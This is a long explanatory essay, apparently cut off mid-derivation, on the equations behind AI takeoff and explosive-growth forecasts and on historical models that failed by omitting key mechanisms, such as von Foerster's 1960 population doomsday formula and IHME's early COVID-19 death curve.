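# Mechanisms that AI takeoff and explosive-growth models may leave out

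## How AI takeoff and growth models work

An AI takeoff model is a set of equations for estimating how fast artificial intelligence will go from automating some human work to automating nearly all of it, or to far exceeding human ability. Economists use closely related growth models to estimate how the same automation would affect output. Both kinds of model take a few inputs, such as computing power, research labour and the share of tasks that machines can perform, and produce a forecast path. Some paths are gentle, while others show explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. In the most extreme case, called hyperbolic growth, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, known as a singularity. Some authors use "explosive" more loosely, for world output growing by about 30% a year or more. An economy growing at a steady 30% a year would be explosive only in this looser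 sense, because its growth rate would not be rising.

Critics object that these models leave out mechanisms that specialists know to be decisive. Leaving out a mechanism can make almost no difference to a model's answer, depending on where the mechanism would enter the equations. Judging the objection therefore requires examining the equations rather than the headline forecasts.

### The ideas equation

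At the core of nearly every such model is one equation for how research turns into better technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which means productivity in a model of the whole economy and usually algorithmic efficiency in a model of AI. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A doubled about every nine months.

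The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A improves. On the right, L is research labour and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ gives the returns to parallel effort. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's results and wait for one another, so λ usually lies below 1, a loss that modellers call the parallelization penalty. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Divide both sides by A and its effect is plain:

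growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%, unless the research workforce grows to make up for it. In models of this kind, which economists call semi-endogenous, research drives growth, but steady growth requires ever more research.

The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the ratio of the two exponents. While the researchers are human, technology's growth rate settles at r times that of the research workforce. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) cite an estimate of about 1/3 for r by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. For semiconductors they infer a value of about 5, because chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months while the workforce behind it grew a fifth as fast. Neither value produces an explosion as long as people do the research, because the number of human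 researchers doesn't rise automatically when A does.

Now suppose that AI systems do all of it. The research workforce becomes the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. So L = C × A, where C is the stock of computing hardware. Put that into the equation and A appears twice:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1. Take β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, so that r = 1.2. The growth rate then varies as A^0.1, and each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 times the length of the first. If λ is 0.4 instead, the exponent is −0.1 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. Times in the table are multiples of the first doubling time.

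| Doublings of A | Time elapsed if λ = 0.6 | Time elapsed if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 13.1 | 97.5 |
| Infinitely many | 14.9 | Never |

Thirty doublings amount to a billionfold gain in efficiency, and λ and β would probably not stay constant over such a range. Cunningham and colleagues themselves note that the exponents can shift as research proceeds, so an acceleration that is self-sustaining today may prove temporary. The singularity is best read as a sign that growth is speeding up, since its exact date results from assuming that the exponents stay constant.

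The algebra also shows that an omitted mechanism's effect depends on which part of the model it changes. Halving δ doubles every entry in the table, which delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. A hard ceiling on A allows growth to accelerate for a while, then ends the acceleration. Lowering the exponent λ − β by slightly more than 0.1 prevents the explosion altogether, and that is a small change when returns are this close to 1.

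Cunningham and colleagues write the same condition as a sum of feedback loops, a form that is easier to extend. One loop runs from the existing stock of ideas to new ideas and has strength 1 − β, since past success makes the next step harder. The other runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and then to research, and its strength in the simple case above is λ. Progress accelerates by itself if the two strengths add up to more than 1. Any further loop adds its own strength to the sum, calculated by multiplying together the percentage changes that a 1% change in each variable causes in the next.

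One such loop runs through the whole economy. Better technology raises output, output pays for more machines, and the machines do research. Trammell and Korinek show that this loop has the same exponent, λ − β, if machines can replace people in research but not in production. If r is 1/3, the exponent is negative, and automated research could not sustain even ordinary exponential growth in a population of constant size. In a growing population, it would raise long-run technological growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, without producing a singularity.

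There could still be a large temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek use the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. They calculate that if software ever matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. A one-off doubling of L would speed up progress for years, even with r well below 1.

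### Tasks and substitution

In the models described so far, AI does either none of the research or all of it. To model anything in between, economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a café that makes cheese sandwiches, the cook can replace cheddar with gouda and customers will barely notice, so the two cheeses have a high σ. Extra cheese can't make up for a shortage of bread, so bread and cheese have a σ near zero. Formally, σ is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that buyers choose when the relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarcer input limits output. Many papers instead use the parameter ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative for complements.

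The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built the framework that joins this idea to automation and growth. Cunningham and colleagues name their 2017 paper as one of the two founding works of the field. In their model, as Trammell and Korinek set it out, production requires a continuous range of tasks that complement one another. Machines or people can do a fraction b of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. As b rises, people crowd into the shrinking remainder, so that every halving of the human-only tasks doubles the labour available for each of them. If capital is abundant, output rises in proportion to

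(1 − b)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = −0.5, which corresponds to σ = 2/3, the exponent is −3. Automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year then yields growth of about 3% a year for as long as the process lasts. Automation can therefore continue without accelerating growth. Two centuries of mechanisation could have proceeded this way, with growth roughly constant. Growth departs from this pattern if automation reaches every task, or comes fast enough that machines and people become interchangeable at the margin.

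Their framework also yields a condition for an explosion with people still needed in both production and research. Let α be the exponent on capital in producing goods and ξ the exponent on capital in research. Capital grows in line with output, so each 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1 − α) per cent, and this larger stock feeds back into research. Growth turns hyperbolic if

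ξ/(1 − α) > β

If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ. With r = 1/3, the condition then requires α above 2/3, about twice capital's share of income today. On those numbers, automating research alone would not be enough, and machines would also have to take over much of production.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

The other founding work came from outside the universities. Tom Davidson wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, from AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and organisations could complete the necessary engineering and reorganisation within a year if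 they made it a priority. Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. With a 5% starting point, one or two lucky successes such as automated driving might be enough to reach it, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition.

In the model, AI ability depends on effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run,

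effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The model treats all progress in algorithms as equivalent to extra hardware. If software becomes ten times as efficient, one operation does the work of ten. This simplification makes the model tractable, but it also assumes that more effective compute can overcome every obstacle.

Takeoff time is then a distance divided by a speed. Davidson based the distance on training requirements. His median guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations, several hundred billion times as many as the 3 × 10^24 in a run that developers had already completed. AI able to do 20% of the tasks would need 10^32 operations, which is 10,000 times fewer. He interpolated the requirements between those two points.

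That gap is among the model's least certain inputs, and Davidson described his evidence for it as weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability among humans and chimpanzees suggested about two. If some tasks require training on problems that take months rather than seconds, the gap could exceed five. He settled on four orders of magnitude and allowed anything from one to eight.

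The speed comes from investment and research. Investment grows at existing rates until AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, when the world "wakes up" to AI's commercial prospects. Davidson estimated that AI able to readily automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Perhaps $20 billion was then going into AI software research, so spending had plenty of room to rise. After the wake-up, global spending on AI chips doubles roughly every three years, and the fraction of those chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Labour and capital for hardware research grow at 17% a year instead of 4%, and labour for software research grows at 25% instead of 20%. The model uses semi-endogenous equations to convert this research effort into progress. Davidson's fit to past data gave about five doublings of computation per dollar for each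 doubling of cumulative hardware research, and 1.25 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of software research; these ratios serve as r.

A rough calculation with human effort alone gave progress of half an order of magnitude a year, enough to close the gap of four orders of magnitude in eight years. A more careful simulation with additional bottlenecks gave twelve years. Davidson then let AI do part of the work, applying the task framework to hardware research, software research and the general economy, with ρ = −0.5. If AI automates half of all tasks, output at least doubles, because people can concentrate on the other half, but it rises at most eightfold however many AI systems are running. If AI automates three-quarters of tasks, output rises by a factor of 4 to 64. He also assumed that some tasks require physical capital, which neither people nor AI can replace. In software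 research, the computing power needed for experiments plays that role. With these changes, the best-guess takeoff fell from twelve years to five.

The well-known three-year figure comes from 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges, which gave a median takeoff of 2.9 years. Among runs that reached full automation by 2100, one in ten took less than 0.8 years and one in ten took more than 12.5. The median is shorter than the best guess for two reasons. Davidson redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which favoured smaller gaps. In many runs, AI research was also easier to automate than other work, so the feedback started early. The median date for full automation was 2043. With a training requirement of around 10^31 operations, the date moved to 2033 and the takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

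Davidson listed the omissions from his 2023 model himself. The model has no lag between developing an AI system and deploying it, no delay while displaced workers move to other tasks, and no data or training environments as an input. It also leaves out companies' incentives, and he described the investment assumptions he used instead as "hacky". He adjusted for some of these omissions by judgement, lengthening takeoff by about 30% for ordinary frictions but adding ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capability. In a companion post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he separated the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of their impact. He expected AI to take about three years to become able to do the remaining tasks, but about ten to go from being used in 20% of tasks to being used in more than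 95%, provided developers could keep it aligned with human aims. Slow adoption, the model's best-known omission, was therefore left out of the equations, and its effect on AI research itself depended on the modeller's judgement.

### A network of feedback loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) replaces Davidson's long simulation from three years earlier with a one-line condition. It models the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Technological feedback connects the sectors directly. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, who improve software and design better chips. Economic feedback works through output, because a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these feedback loops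 overcomes the diminishing returns to ideas.

According to Davidson and colleagues, AI must perform just 13% of tasks to reach that point if automation happens everywhere, 17% if it happens only in software and hardware research, and 20% if it happens only in hardware research.

A simplified version of the model shows where numbers of this size come from. In this version, AI labour is the product of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and spending on chips, which is proportional to output. Consider a sector where AI does a fraction f of the research, and where AI and human tasks combine with σ equal to 1. If AI labour grows by 1%, total research effort in that sector grows by f per cent. The sector's technology eventually improves by f × r per cent, which in turn increases AI labour. The process sustains itself if this feedback raises AI labour by more than 1% in total.

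We assume returns of 5 for hardware, 1 (rounded) for software, and 1/3 for the rest of technology, and we set capital's exponent α to 1/3.

| Loop | What happens | Strength when fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | Better chips run more AI labour | 5 |
| Software research | Better algorithms run more AI labour | 1 |
| Other research | Productivity raises output, which buys machines and chips | (1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.5 |
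| Production of goods | AI workers raise output, which buys machines and chips | 1 |

Growth becomes explosive when the strengths of the loops, each multiplied by the fraction automated (f), add up to more than 1. With hardware research alone, 5f must exceed 1, so f must exceed 20%. Adding software raises the sum to 6f and lowers the threshold to about 17%. With all four loops, the sum is 7.5f and the threshold is about 13%.

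The same sum helps to explain a simulation reported by Davidson and colleagues, in which fully automated software research and 5% automation in the other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Software contributes 1, which is exactly the threshold, and the other loops at 5% automation add about 0.3, which takes the total above it. Whether r for software is a little above or a little below 1 therefore matters somewhat less once the model includes hardware and the wider economy, since even weak loops elsewhere can make up a small shortfall.

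These low thresholds depend heavily on the figure of 5 for hardware's returns, which is two-thirds of the total. If hardware's returns were 2.5 instead, the threshold for hardware alone would double to 40%, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise to 20%. The figure of 5 also assumes, as Trammell and Korinek state, that chip research did not benefit from progress in other industries. If it did, the chip workforce achieved less by its own efforts than the ratio implies.

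Growth can also stay slow long after the threshold is crossed. At 14% automation everywhere, the loops return barely more than they receive, and the acceleration could take generations to become noticeable. The condition doesn't depend on how long a loop takes to complete, so a ten-year loop counts as much as a one-month loop. When σ is 1, a fixed share of automation keeps its full effect however scarce human labour becomes relative to AI. When σ is below 1, the effect fades as the human tasks become the limit, although Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

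### Who builds the models

The suspicion that these are outsiders' models has some basis. Davidson's 2023 report came from a philanthropic funder and extended Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy framework for forecasting when human-level AI would arrive. In the acknowledgements, Davidson thanks AI forecasters, AI safety researchers and philosophers, including Carlsmith. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). But the equations were standard growth economics from the beginning, and some economists were involved early. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, commented on the 2023 report and later co-authored its successor, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American outlet for new work in economics.

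By September 2026 the mix of backgrounds had widened further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has nine authors, including researchers at Stanford, Virginia, Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, MIT and Yale, and two from METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. The group has expertise in growth theory, but most of its members work outside the places where the missing mechanisms would operate: chip factories, power companies, regulators' offices and AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues have to infer the laboratories' spending and research productivity from scattered public data, and they ask the companies to disclose both.

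## What outside modellers missed in population, economics and epidemics

Every model leaves out most of the real system, so an omission alone doesn't count against a forecast. Here, an omitted mechanism means a causal process that operates in the real system, is not represented by any variable or fitted parameter in the model, and would change the answer to the question people are using the model to settle.

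Other faults can look like omissions from outside. One is a wrong parameter value. Setting r at 1.2 when the true value is 0.8 makes a model predict an explosion instead of a slowdown, but the model includes diminishing returns to research either way, and better data would correct the error. Another is a wrong curve, where the model has the right variables but relates them incorrectly, for example by holding an exponent constant when the real one drifts. A third is a stated limit of scope, which is an exclusion the author discloses. Davidson said that his 2023 model had no lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. Such a limit becomes an omission when somebody uses the forecast to answer the excluded question, for example by taking a date for AI's abilities as a date for their effect on jobs.

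### A doomsday date for population

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who wrote it, worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Students of population often used the logistic curve, in which growth slows as crowding increases. The engineers reversed the sign. People communicate and form coalitions, they argued, so a larger population should cope better with its environment, and its growth rate should rise with its size N:

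growth rate of N = a N^(1/k)

The solution is a hyperbola:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the best-fitting constants were K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, which falls in mid-November 2026. As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. Under the 1960 formula, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so growth is faster than exponential growth, which has a fixed doubling time and never reaches infinity. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) wrongly called it exponential.

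The formula fit the past well, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. The engineers calculated that Charlemagne, given the formula and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They put the uncertainty in their own prediction at five and a half years. That margin covered only the uncertainty in the formula's constants and left out the chance that the formula would stop holding.

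The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

World population stayed ahead of the predicted curve for three decades. Stuart Umpleby returned to the subject in *Science* in 1987 with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates the start of the lag to about 1993. This difference is too small to matter, because population then fell behind quickly.

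Anyone tracking the growth rate instead of the total would have seen the formula failing much sooner. It predicted growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked in the early 1960s, according to comments by the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen relayed by UA.News, and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1980. The total stayed above the curve for another decade or so only because it was already ahead. The population is now growing at 0.84% a year.

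With any positive k, the formula requires the growth rate to rise as the population increases, so adjusting the constants can't make it reproduce a rate that has been falling for sixty years. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, offers an alternative with doomsday around 2100 and k = 1.17, which also fits the population totals reasonably well. But those constants imply that growth rose from about 0.8% a year in 1960 to 1.6% in 2026, whereas the real rate fell from about 2% to 0.84%.

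The same page attributes the failure to the model's lack of finite resources. Shortages of food and land don't explain the timing very well, since birth rates fell in countries that were getting richer and better fed. Demographers already had a name for this pattern, the demographic transition, in which families choose to have fewer children as child deaths fall and incomes and schooling rise. Much of Europe had been through it by 1960. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then, according to IBTimes UK.

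The engineers proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the average family at a little over two children, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate roughly in half. The birth rate later fell by about that much, in most countries without any central control. The engineers' equation did not allow for a birth rate that responds to development by itself.

### An economic mechanism for the same curve

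"Coalitions" was a thin explanation for a hyperbola that fits two thousand years of data. The economist Michael Kremer gave a better one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), based on two assumptions. The first is that before modern times, people had as many surviving children as the land could feed, so any improvement in technology soon led to more people instead of higher incomes. The second is that each person was about as likely as any other to have a useful idea, which others could copy at no cost, so more people meant faster progress.

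In the notation of the ideas equation, Kremer's simplest case has λ = 1 and β = 0, with the whole population as the research workforce:

growth rate of A = δ N

Let γ be the share of land in production, and hold the amount of land fixed. Output per person is then proportional to A N^(−γ). If population always adjusts until output per person is back at subsistence, N must grow in proportion to A^(1/γ), and so

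growth rate of N = (δ/γ) N

The growth rate is proportional to population, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. His fitted value was 0.99.

The derivation also holds with some diminishing returns. If ideas get harder to find, the growth rate of N varies as N^(λ−βγ), and growth still accelerates as long as r > γ. This is easier to satisfy than r > 1, the condition for AI systems doing research on fixed hardware. With land's share at a third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supported 3% more people, whereas a 1% gain in software efficiency allows only 1% more AI researchers to run.

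Kremer used a natural experiment to test whether larger populations invent more. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and from each other. The theory predicts that technology would advance faster in the larger regions, and by 1500 the regions did rank in the same order by technology as by size. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only a few regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

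The fuller version of Kremer's model also includes the demographic transition. Population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls with income once they are richer, so the link from technology to population eventually weakens. Unlike von Foerster's formula, which could only be right or wrong as a whole, Kremer's model identifies which link broke, so we can ask whether something else could replace it. In growth models with AI, machines fill that role, and their numbers can grow without people having more children.

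David Roodman returned to the curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, which also funded Davidson's report. He fitted a hyperbolic model to twelve thousand years of world output instead of population, and added random shocks so that the model gave a range of dates at which output would become infinite, with a median of 2047. Growth since the 1970s has been below the model's central path, a warning sign similar to the one in population growth in 1980. Roodman did not expect output to become infinite, but took the result as a sign that the long-run growth process is unstable. He also showed that adding the depletion of natural resources to such a model can turn an explosion into a collapse. His fit is evidence that accelerating growth is historically normal, but it doesn't show whether the link between output and the number of researchers will be restored,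 because almost all of his data come from before that link broke.

### Wealth without production

Econophysics uses methods from statistical physics to study markets and economies. In 2006 the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod criticised it in "Worrying Trends in Econophysics", published in the journal *Physica A*. *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007), an essay by a former statistical physicist, describes the four as fellow travellers of the movement with little time for mainstream economics. They complained that econophysicists did not know the existing economic research, resisted rigorous statistical methods, and expected to find universal laws in too many kinds of economic activity. They worried most about the theoretical models. Physicists had borrowed models in which colliding particles exchange energy without creating any, and replaced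 the energy with money.

In the simplest of these models, two people meet at random, pool their money and split it at random, and then another pair does the same. Even if everyone starts with the same amount, inequality emerges and settles into a stable pattern much like the distribution of energy in a gas. A review of the field, *Econophysics, Statistical Mechanics Approach to* (2007), derives a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of 1/2 for individuals and 3/8 for families, both close to American income data. According to the review, however, the models fail to generate the separate upper class visible in the same data.

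In a model that contains only exchange, the total never changes, so economic growth is zero by assumption. Gallegati and his co-authors accepted that this might be adequate for a society of hunter-gatherers. In an industrial economy, however, income comes from production, which such a model leaves out.

Quevedo and Quimbay (2019), in *Piketty's second fundamental law of capitalism as an emergent property*, put production back into one of the best-known exchange models. Pairs of traders produce goods and save a fraction of them, s, instead of consuming everything. A second parameter, which can be written h, measures how strongly people prefer to hold on to their wealth when they trade. Each trade raises the pair's combined wealth by the fraction

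s(1 − h)/(h − s)

With s = 0 the gain is zero, and the model reduces to the old one. With h = 0.8 and s = 0.4 the gain is 20% for every trade. In simulations with 1,000 traders, total production grew exponentially. The distribution, which the original model had seemed to get right, also changed. The curve that fitted the exchange-only model no longer fitted, and inequality rose with saving.

Leaving production out of an exchange model is partly defensible. *Kinetic models of immediate exchange* (2015) points out that exchange models can be interpreted as having homogeneous production and consumption. If production made everyone richer by the same percentage, nobody's share would change, and a model of shares could safely ignore it. This defence fails for Quevedo and Quimbay's version, because the gains there depend on who trades with whom. It also fails for anyone who wants to know the size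 of the economy instead of how people divide it.

The physicist Joseph McCauley, in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, accepted much of the critique. He agreed that money is not conserved, because credit creates and destroys it, but denied that econophysics in general assumed otherwise, and listed research groups from Boston to Palermo that had never done so. He rejected the proposed remedy. He thought economists' standard theories of production had no better empirical support than their theories of exchange, and that physicists would be safer ignoring them. This is a fair warning that a critic can be right that a mechanism is missing and still offer a poor model of it, but it doesn't justify a model that leaves out production entirely.

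The 2007 essay called the original complaints fair but too mild, and suggested that the habit came from physicists' training on phase transitions, such as the point at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Near a phase transition, materials that differ in almost every detail behave alike, so a crude model can give exact answers, and physicists learn that details don't matter. The essay's example is the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win. Physicists gave the players look-up tables for turning recent results into choices, and claimed lessons for financial markets. Psychologists and economists had already run experiments on how people choose in competitive situations. The behaviour they found looked nothing like the tables, and nobody had shown that the difference was harmless.

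In 2016, Ormerod reviewed the dispute ten years on. He thought econophysics had added to scientific knowledge but still had little influence on economists or policymakers, and that it still neglected economic research and had statistical weaknesses. Gallegati (2016), in *Beyond econophysics (not to mention mainstream economics)*, was more positive about the results, crediting the field with findings on the distribution of income and wealth that mainstream models could not explain. Economists had suffered a worse embarrassment themselves, and specialists' standard models can also leave out the decisive mechanism. Europhysics News' *Econophysics* (2019) recalls that Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate in economics, declared in 2003 that the central problem of preventing depressions had been solved, five years before the financial crisis.

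### A death curve without transmission

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, is best known for estimating deaths from each cause around the world. In March 2020 it released forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospital demand for each American state, which quickly became some of the most widely quoted in the country. Although the institute worked in public health, its first model left out transmission, the process at the centre of epidemiologists' models.

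The model fitted an S-shaped curve, the Gaussian error function, to cumulative deaths per head. This curve implies that daily deaths rise and fall symmetrically. Its parameters set the final death rate, the date of the peak and how sharply deaths rose towards it, but the equation did not represent one person infecting another. Few places had yet passed a peak, so the institute relied at first on data from Wuhan, in China, and adjusted for the timing of social distancing measures.

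The way infections spread gives no reason to expect deaths to fall as fast as they rose. In the simplest transmission model, infections grow or shrink at a rate proportional to R − 1, where R is the number of people each case infects. If R starts at 2.5 and restrictions lower it to 0.9, R − 1 goes from +1.5 to −0.1, so infections decline fifteen times more slowly than they grew. If people then relax and R goes back above 1, deaths climb again, which a single bell curve cannot represent.

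IHME's first forecast was for about 81,000 American deaths over four months, with daily deaths below ten by early June. Its range, from about 38,000 to 162,000, contained the eventual count. The forecast became less accurate with more data. On 8 April the institute cut its central forecast to about 60,000 deaths by early August, with an upper limit near 127,000. Recorded deaths passed 60,000 before the end of April and stood above 150,000 in early August. When deaths levelled off near the April peak, the fitted curve projected too rapid a decline.

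Nicholas Jewell, Joseph Lewnard and Britta Jewell published an early criticism, *Caution Warranted* (2020), in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They warned that the projections were not based on how the disease spreads and depended on distancing working elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. In *Learning as We Go* (2020), Roman Marchant and colleagues checked the model's next-day forecasts for individual states. The actual figure should have fallen outside a 95% range 5% of the time, but it did so as much as 70% of the time. Slow-acting mechanisms have little effect on a next-day forecast, so this result also points to a simpler statistical fault, which is that the ranges were too narrow.

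In early May IHME switched to a hybrid that included a transmission model, which tracks people moving from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered. Its forecast for early August rose to about 134,000 deaths, which was still too low but far closer than before. New assumptions about people's movements also contributed to the rise, so the transmission equations were not the only cause.

The episode gives little reason to leave forecasts to people with the right credentials. Youyang Gu, a data scientist with no background in epidemiology, built a simple transmission model by himself that spring and used machine learning to set its parameters. His model forecast American deaths better than many institutional models, including IHME's.

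### Three questions for an alleged omission

A mechanism that seems to be missing from a model may already be reflected in a fitted parameter. Davidson's estimate of the returns to software research comes from past research, which included failed experiments and queues for computers, so lowering the estimate to account for those frictions would count them twice. However, a fitted parameter accounts for a friction only while that friction stays in the same proportion to everything else. Von Foerster's constants reflected birth rates from Roman times to 1958, but they no longer applied once families began to behave differently. In AI models, fitted parameters are most likely to be wrong where automation changes the mix of inputs, for instance by multiplying research labour while the stock of chips stays the same.

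Whether an omitted limit matters depends partly on whether it binds within the forecast period. The demographic transition barely mattered to a forecast for 1990, but by 2020 the formula gave more than three times the true population. A limit ten doublings of A away might take decades to reach at a steady pace, but could take only a few years in a model with a strong feedback loop. Models that forecast faster growth therefore have to account for more distant limits.

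A mechanism left out of a model may prevent the predicted result, limit it or only delay it. Falling birth rates prevented the population singularity, because the growth rate stopped rising with population size. A land shortage alone would have let growth accelerate up to a ceiling. In the ideas equation, preventing the result corresponds to a lower exponent λ − β, limiting it to a ceiling on A, and delaying it to a smaller δ. Evidence that something would slow AI research is not enough to establish which of these three effects it would have.

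The questions apply whether a missing mechanism makes a forecast too high or too low. Von Foerster's omission made the forecast too high, IHME's helped to make its forecast too low, and exchange-only models rule out growth altogether. A forecast of modest growth from AI may have left out a feedback loop, so modellers should ask the same questions about it as about a forecast of explosive growth.

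The comparison with AI models is weak in some important ways. Von Foerster's group were engineers writing about population, but several of the people behind the recent AI models are growth economists working in their own field, so a charge of ignorance has to concern something outside growth theory. These three cases are also famous because something went wrong, so they are little help in estimating how often outsiders' models fail. The largest difference is in the evidence. Population statistics eventually showed that the 1960 formula was wrong, and the epidemic showed within weeks that IHME's curve was wrong, but no economy or laboratory has yet gone from human research to fully automated research. Both critics and modellers of AI therefore have to argue from the parts of the process that they can measure.

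## Tasks that hold back the whole economy

A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, much as it did for a century before that. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses this contrast to explain why very capable AI might raise economic growth only slowly. Charles Jones, who helped develop the task framework of automation, argues that tasks computers can do, such as inverting a large matrix, became almost free, while the work around them, such as deciding which matrix is worth inverting, did not.

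Making almost anything takes many different tasks. A hospital needs diagnosis, surgery, nursing, cleaning and billing. These tasks are complements, so extra billing can't make up for missing nurses, and σ between them is below 1. Some tasks improve slowly because machines can't do them and people do them about as fast as they did two generations ago. Overall growth then depends more and more on these slow tasks, which economists call weak links, however fast the others improve. This conclusion follows mathematically from the premises, so any dispute has to be about how strongly tasks complement each other and how long the slow ones stay slow.

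The economist William Baumol described one version of this in the 1960s. A string quartet still needs four players and half an hour to perform a piece, as it did in Schubert's lifetime, while factories keep getting more productive. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or too few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Suppose people want goods and concerts in equal numbers, and each takes half the workforce. If factory productivity rises tenfold, workers move from factories to concert halls, and the economy can produce 1.8 times as much of both. Even if factory productivity rose without limit, the economy could produce at most twice as much of both, because nearly everyone would already be working in music.

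Michael Kremer, who built the economic model of population growth, published a different version in 1993 as the O-ring theory of economic development. The name comes from the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on workers getting every step right. If a product takes twenty steps and workers get each one right 99% of the time, 82% of the products are sound. At 95% per step, only 36% are. If nineteen steps are perfect but the twentieth fails half the time, half the products still fail. Fixing that step becomes more valuable as the others improve.

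Jones applies the same idea to radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because software would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and cheaper scan-reading can make the rest worth more.

### The ceiling on gains from perfect machines

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for how much an economy would gain if machines did some of its tasks infinitely well. Split the tasks into those that machines will perfect and all the rest. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, output Y satisfies

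Y^ρ = term for the perfected tasks + term for the rest

Each term is a constant times that group's output raised to the power ρ. In a competitive market, a group's fraction of the sum equals its share of total costs, so the perfected tasks account for a fraction s and the rest for 1 − s. Since ρ is negative for complements, the first term shrinks to zero as the output of the perfected tasks goes to infinity. Y^ρ falls to 1 − s times its old value, and solving for Y gives

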